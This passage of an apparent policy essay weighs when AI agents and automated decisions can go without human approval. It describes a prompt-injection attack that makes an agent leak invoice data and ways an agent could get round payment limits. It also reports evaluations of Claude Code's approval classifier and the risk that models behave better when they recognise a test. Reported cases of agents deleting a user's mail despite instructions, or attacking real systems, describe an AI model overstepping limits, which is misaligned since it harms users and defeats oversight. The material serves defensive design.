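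The office should enforce these rules outside the agent, for example by having the payment service reject any supplier that is not on an approved list. An instruction to the agent is much weaker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

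### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Rules for single actions can fail when the actions combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

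The payment rule has the same weakness. The agent could split a €4,900 payment into ten payments of €490, which is why the office needs a daily limit. It could also change a known supplier's bank details and then pay a fraudster €500 without approval. The change to the record is easy to reverse, but the payment may not be. The office should therefore classify an action by what it makes possible as well as by its immediate effect, and treat new bank details like a new supplier.

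Software can help by tracking where the contents of each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89% of 120 violations in a test. When it could also block actions, the share of attempts that led to an unsafe result fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. That rate would still be too high for payments to strangers.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Action-by-action exemptions only make sense if people pay attention to the approvals that remain. Some of the most detailed data come from Anthropic and concern its agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

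A high approval rate, like a caseworker's low override rate, doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are safe. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Approving a plan might be a better use of their attention than approving every step, but only if the agent then follows the plan.

A planted error gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Even so, the result suggests that the finance office's staff, who would approve 50 emails a day, could miss a harmful one.

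Experienced users hand over more control. In an earlier Anthropic study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which may be a sensible way to supervise work they understand.

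*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out the sessions in which it caused no damage.

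### Better prompts and standing rules

More informative prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
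| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 55% to 24% is large. However, each decision takes twice as long, so an organisation can use good prompts only if it asks for fewer approvals. Unsafe requests would be much rarer in real work than in this experiment.

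Users could instead set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

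The standing rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead under them, compared with roughly 40% under individual approval and 46% under automated review. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. The experiment suggests that an organisation should not expect each employee to write standing rules, but it does not show that such rules are bad in themselves, because Yan compared whole designs. The finance office's ban on paying new suppliers works because the individual user cannot change it to "ask".

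### A second model as the approver

In automated approval, a second AI model screens the agent's actions, and a person sees only some of them. Anthropic's version for Claude Code works like this:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead.
2. Edits to files within the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier checks almost everything else, including commands and web requests. It makes a quick judgement and reasons more carefully about anything it flags.
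4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals.

The classifier receives the user's instructions and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. Unlike the selective automation described earlier, this design refers cases to a person after repeated blocks, not when a validated confidence score is low. If the classifier misses a single dangerous action, the system does not refer it to a person.

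Anthropic found that the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The second sample is small, so the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. The quick judgement alone missed 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

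In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also gave the dangerous commands to the classifier. The published totals imply these results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised this to 89.6%. This is unusually direct evidence of how much human review adds to another safeguard, in this case almost nothing. But Anthropic designed the prompts, sells the product and tested people against commands that were clearly dangerous. The comparison supports no longer asking tired users to answer routine prompts, but it offers little guidance on careful reviewers with better information. Anthropic made automated approval the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes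 changes to live systems themselves.

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates where the danger depends on what the user meant. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which Anthropic's system missed up to 81% of forbidden actions, and 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. An exemption for "reversible" edits can therefore let an agent bypass the check.

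Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, looked for the cause. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The researchers replayed 143 such actions from three products, first with the original requests and then with the missing limits written out:

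| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% and 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% and 2% |

Stronger models did not reliably help, because most of the limits were missing from the information the checker had. When the agents were given the limits and repeated the tasks, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the added limits were complete, whereas real instructions rarely are. Still, writing down what an agent may access or change looks like an easier improvement than asking people to approve more actions.

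With the limits stated, the Codex checker rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but still approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. This matters for any exemption based on risk, because low risk can justify letting an agent act without asking a person, but it doesn't justify letting the agent delete files that the user had no right to delete.

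### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched guidance on AI agents in January 2026. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework is advice to organisations, so it does not lift any legal duty, but it shows what an action-level approach could look like in law.

IMDA asks organisations to judge an agent's risk by factors including its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether people can reverse its actions. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. If no approver is available, or the agent attempts something that no policy covers, the system should refuse the action by default. Organisations should also check whether their reviewers are still paying attention by tracking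 how often they reject actions and how quickly they respond.

One of IMDA's case studies concerns Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether human review was feasible:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with a sample audit every two weeks |
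| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

This is a sensible structure, but the first row shows that reversibility is hard to judge. Dayos argues that its staff can correct errors there without lasting damage. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back an hour later does not recover the files the impostor copied. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate from the audits, so an outsider cannot tell whether exempting the 60% was justified.

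In Tencent's coding agent, another of the case studies, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. That seems the wrong way round, since commands can do more damage. The agent partly makes up for this by asking for approval again when an approved type of command looks suspicious.

IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. That is reasonable for an internal helpdesk, but when an agent acts on members of the public, it has the same weakness as the AI Act's undefined "acceptable" risk, because the organisation judging the risk saves money while other people are harmed by the agent's mistakes.

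### When a model recognises a test

All these error rates come from tests, so they apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

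If an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured violation rate will be 0.2%. A larger sample does not fix this. After 10,000 test tasks and 20 violations, the usual upper confidence limit would be about 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. It is unclear how large the effect is in ordinary office work. An organisation can reduce the problem by auditing a random sample of the agent's live actions, and should do so before it relies on a test to remove human oversight.

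### When the assumed safeguard is missing

A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Suppose a security firm asks an agent to break into a practice network and tells it that every machine it can reach is simulated. If a configuration error has left the network connected to the internet, the agent might attack a real business and treat any sign that the business is real as part of the exercise.

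The risk assessment for such a test depends on whether the target is isolated. An attack on a sealed-off practice network harms nobody, and the network is easy to reset, so a tester can reasonably let the agent act without approval. The same attack over the internet can hit a company that never agreed to take part. An action-level exemption should therefore name the safeguards it depends on, and software outside the agent should check that they work before each session and withdraw the exemption if they don't. The finance office could have the agent's account try to pay one cent to an unlisted test supplier each morning. If the payment goes through, a person should approve every payment until someone has repaired the block.

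Automated monitoring needs the same kind of check. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

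## Are there decisions that no evidence should exempt?

Some lawyers and philosophers argue that certain decisions need a person, however good the evidence for the system is. On this view, better monitoring and tests can justify wider exemptions for other decisions, but not for these. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States have all endorsed a right to a human decision in some form, though often only in ethics guidelines.

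A system might make fewer serious mistakes than officials do when refusing someone income support, releasing a prisoner early, or issuing a resident's parking permit. Even if good tests showed this for all three decisions, people who disagree about human oversight would still give different answers about which to exempt.

### Oversight as a means to an end

If human oversight exists to prevent harm, there is no reason to keep it once it stops doing so, and keeping it can do harm. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to letting people choose where to look. They found defective pipes far less often, and some households presumably kept bad pipes for longer as a result.

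The fullest argument against a general right to a human decision is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to make reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

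Huq argues that adding a person often increases errors and makes decisions less consistent. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Consistency alone is not enough, since a formula can be consistently too harsh, but a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case.

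He also doubts that people always treat each other with more dignity than machines do. Claimants may have to describe embarrassing problems to a stranger who judges them within minutes and may dislike them. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese adds that some claimants wait years for a human decision, and predicts that people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision instead.

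Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. But he would keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgement and decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict.

That exception is broader than it first seems. A system may be able to predict that a prisoner has a 15% chance of committing another crime, but whether that risk justifies another year in prison is a moral question, which people must answer even on the risk-based view. They could, however, answer it once by setting a threshold for all prisoners, and let the system decide individual cases.

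### What the state owes the person

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) makes a rights-based argument that applies even if AI systems are accurate. When someone receives a life sentence, or learns that an insurer won't pay for a life-saving treatment, the person making and communicating the decision should understand what it means for that particular life, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. An AI system might reach the same verdict, but it cannot take responsibility for it, and leaving the decision to the system disrespects the person affected even if the verdict is right.

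Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument, according to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. They think people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, because this makes them take the process seriously. A judge could one day be a defendant and go to prison, which cannot happen to a machine.

Facing the people affected may also keep officials thinking about whether the rules are fair. A parole board member who has to tell prisoners that they will miss their children growing up may start to question the policy. Susienka worries that this questioning would be lost even if an AI system applied the law exactly as a judge would. She may be right, but having that conversation every week could also make officials numb.

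Ordinary human oversight often fails this standard too. A caseworker who spends one minute on a file and never speaks to the applicant hardly bears the moral weight of the refusal. Susienka doubts that the power to override an AI is enough, because people under pressure will seldom use it and may only be there to take the blame. Anyone who accepts her argument should therefore be dissatisfied with most existing oversight as well as with its removal.

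She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If a treatment fails in 95% of similar patients, a doctor has good reason to expect it to fail in the next one. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a more workable requirement. Before applying a statistical rule to someone, the decision-maker must rule out that the person is an exception, and must try harder to do so when the possible harm is greater. An applicant may have missed a deadline because her child was in hospital, and the form may have no field for that. Solove and Matsumi warn in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that leaving out such facts changes the nature of the decision.

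The disagreement is clearest in the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling, but replies that every system makes some errors, including criminal courts, so the main question is whether the system that judged Taylor was bad. This is a good argument about how to design a system, but it gives Taylor no reason to accept being homeless. On the rights-based view, she deserved a person's attention even if the system was the best available.

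Turning this view into law is difficult. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that nobody has yet worked out how to assess risks to human dignity, which the law treats as inviolable. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* says that a right to a human decision is harder to derive from existing human rights than other digital rights are, so it would have to be a new right.

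### Do people give better reasons?

Defenders of human decisions often argue that only a person can explain how they reached a result. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, challenges this with an imaginary judge who must decide whether someone can claim damages after being injured so that others could be saved. The judge is torn equally between two legal theories. The case looks easy under either theory, but the two give opposite answers, and under each one the other's answer is a serious mistake.

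When nothing favors one theory over the other, the judge can rationally flip a coin. But a judgment that mentioned the coin would be wrong under both theories, since the case is not a toss-up under either. The judge therefore writes an opinion that gives only the reasons from the theory the coin selected. Those reasons may be good, but they are not how the judge chose. Cox argues that if a mismatch between stated and actual reasons rules out machines, it also counts against conscientious judges.

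Reasons are still useful, mainly because they tell a refused applicant what to dispute. If she is told "Your income was above the limit in March", she can check that against a payslip, whether or not it describes how the official or the software actually reached the decision. But software can often give that reason too, so the need for reasons is a weak argument for requiring a person. It is more important that the applicant can respond. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* calls this answerability, and defines it as being able to reach a human who has the authority to review and change the result.

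Cox is just as critical of Huq and Coglianese, because a right to a better decision assumes that we know which decision is better. Suppose a parole official is 60% confident that only public safety matters, and 40% confident that a prisoner who has served a fair term should go free unless the danger is serious. In one case, safety slightly favours keeping the prisoner, but on the other view this would be a grave wrong. With invented scores for how wrong each choice would be:

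| Choice | If only safety matters (60%) | If liberty comes first (40%) | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in prison | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Release | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Cox sees a danger in fixing a machine's objective in advance. A system built only on the more likely view would keep holding a prisoner whom an official would release after considering the stakes on both views.

A designer could build both views into the system but would then have to choose how to weight them, and nobody agrees on how to compare a score of 10 under one moral theory with a score of 1 under another. Parole boards have no agreed method either, and many of their members may follow the view they find most convincing. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep a system's goals open to revision, but a weaker one for having a person decide every case.

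### Harm that nobody can reverse

The precautionary argument starts from the fact that people can learn from mistakes only if they can recover from them. In a joint statement, the European Commission's ethics advisers and chief scientific advisers would let lower-risk uses advance faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, November 2026). The S7 and SSH7 national science academies go further in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), arguing that AI systems will need formal safety guarantees as they become more capable and the risks to human control grow.

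Testing cannot settle whether to exempt a system if its worst failure is too rare to appear in any feasible test. Suppose officials make 10,000 prison release decisions a year and get 1% wrong, independently of each other. They will make about 100 errors in a typical year, and almost never more than 130. Now suppose a system makes no errors in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year a fault makes all 10,000 decisions wrong. Its long-run average is also 100 errors a year.

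Someone who cares only about the average would see no difference between the two. But 10,000 wrong decisions in one year could do far more than 100 times the damage of 100 wrong decisions, because the courts and police could not cope and the public might stop trusting the parole system. A good risk assessment should include that extra damage. People who take the precautionary view would go further and accept somewhat more harm on average to avoid the disaster.

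Neither position requires a person to approve every release. If somebody monitors the overall results and can halt the system within a week, the fault causes about 190 wrong decisions instead of 10,000. The argument therefore strongly supports having somebody monitor the system and keeping the power to stop it.

The power to stop an AI system is useful only if people can act faster than the harm spreads. A week may be enough time to intervene in prison releases, but not when software could damage a power grid in seconds. In that case, the only safe precaution may be to limit what the software can do. Stopping a system must also be safe. If an agency switches off its benefits system with nobody to take over, for example, families go unpaid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, warns that it will become harder to exert meaningful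 control over advanced AI in the coming years. If that is right, legislatures should be especially slow to grant exemptions that weaken people's ability to stop such systems.

However, irreversibility isn't always a reason to leave a decision to humans. If officials wrongly keep someone in prison for another year, that person can't get the year back, and by assumption officials make this mistake more often than the system does.

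### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, as with the margin in a medical trial, and that choice can be unfair even when the figures are right.

Michigan's automated fraud findings illustrate why the agency should not decide alone. The unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after the software's launch, according to Huq's later *Psyche* essay, "When a machine does you wrong, what should you do". Most of the software's accusations were false, but they brought in money. Green's proposal that agencies justify their oversight before launch would help only if someone with no financial interest in the system judged the justification.

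A vote in a legislature is better but may not be enough. Most voters don't expect to need income support, and in many countries prisoners cannot vote, so a majority can approve a risk that others will bear. Susienka wants public deliberation to determine which decisions need a person. Deliberation about benefits should include people who have claimed them, and deliberation about prison release should include former prisoners and victims of crime.

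Giving people a say may still lead to worse results, as it did in Flint. A community is arguably entitled to accept those results for its own water pipes. But it should first know roughly how many more defective pipes will stay in the ground, and the households that would keep them should have a say too.

### Applying the four views

| View | Benefits refusal | Prison release | Parking permit |
|---|---|---|---|
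| Risk-based | Exempt if review prevents no harm | Automate the prediction, but let people decide how much risk justifies detention | Exempt |
| Rights-based | Someone hears the applicant and can change the result | A person decides every case | A person considers unusual cases |
| Precautionary | Limit daily refusals and keep the power to stop | Introduce slowly and keep the power to stop | Correct mistakes afterwards |
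| Institutional | Claimants help set the error limit | Lawmakers decide after hearing prisoners and victims | The local council decides |

Most people who wrongly lose a parking permit can park elsewhere for a week, but a resident who can barely walk may be unable to leave home without a space outside the door. An exemption for a whole category of minor decisions therefore needs a quick way for people to explain why their case isn't minor.

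Prison release has the strongest case for requiring human oversight every time. It involves moral judgement as well as prediction, and the prisoner has a great deal to lose. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in 2016, when it ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A right to human review on request would protect only the prisoner. The future victim of a wrongly released prisoner cannot ask for a review, because nobody knows yet who that victim will be.

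### Is review on request enough?

Review on request may satisfy much of the rights-based objection to automated benefit refusals, and at lower cost than checking every case. Suppose the agency refuses 20,000 of its 100,000 applications a year, and a caseworker works about 1,670 hours:

| Arrangement | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute check of every application | 10 |
| One-hour hearing for every refused applicant | 12 |
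| One-hour hearing for the 10% of refused applicants who ask | 1.2 |
| Five-minute call to every refused applicant, and a hearing for the 30% who accept | 4.6 |

The ten-minute check is expensive, and the caseworker reads the file without speaking to the applicant. A hearing on request lets applicants explain themselves to someone who can change the result. If the agency wants to respect applicants, it would do better to spend the money on hearings.

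In Psyche, Huq objects that wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal and will sometimes persuade reviewers to overturn correct decisions. When the International Baccalaureate cancelled its 2020 exams and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students partly from past data, the students could not appeal against the predictions. Huq argues that individual appeals against such grades would mostly help wealthy students. He prefers compulsory audits, which can find faults that affect everyone.

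Audits are necessary, but they don't replace appeals, because a family that has already been refused still needs an explanation and perhaps its money. The agency can also reduce the inequality by calling every refused applicant and offering a hearing, as in the last row of the table. This costs nearly four times as much as waiting for people to ask, but less than half as much as checking every application.

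The reviewer must also be independent of the software. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft decisions in unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. This makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. Applicants could have a hearing, a written decision and a human signature without anyone having thought carefully about their case.

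Review on request cannot fully satisfy Susienka, who wants a person to take responsibility for the decision before it reaches the person affected. If benefits are refused, a prompt call and continued payments to existing claimants during the review would reduce the difference between reviewing the decision before and after it is issued. A prisoner may spend several more weeks in a cell before even a prompt review.

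### Where facts could end the disagreement

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could measure how long people take to stop a faulty system, which people ask for a review, and whether claimants feel more respected when dealing with a hurried official or using a well-designed website. If officials who meet prisoners were no more likely to question harsh rules than officials who only read files, one argument for human decisions would be weaker.

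Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose officials would wrongly keep 100 people in prison each year and an AI system would wrongly keep 50, with all else equal. Someone who takes the risk-based view would use the system. Susienka's argument would still favour the officials, because even a correct decision by a machine can fail to respect the prisoner. Following her argument would mean wrongly keeping 50 more people in prison each year, and no further measurement could show whether respect for prisoners justifies that.

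A legislature could avoid part of this choice by keeping someone in prison only if an official and the system independently support it. If both would wrongly detain the same 20 people, this rule would reduce wrongful detentions to 20, and a person would still take responsibility for each one. It would also release more people who go on to commit crimes. The size of that increase is a factual question, but deciding how large an increase to accept requires a value judgment, and potential victims should have a say in it.
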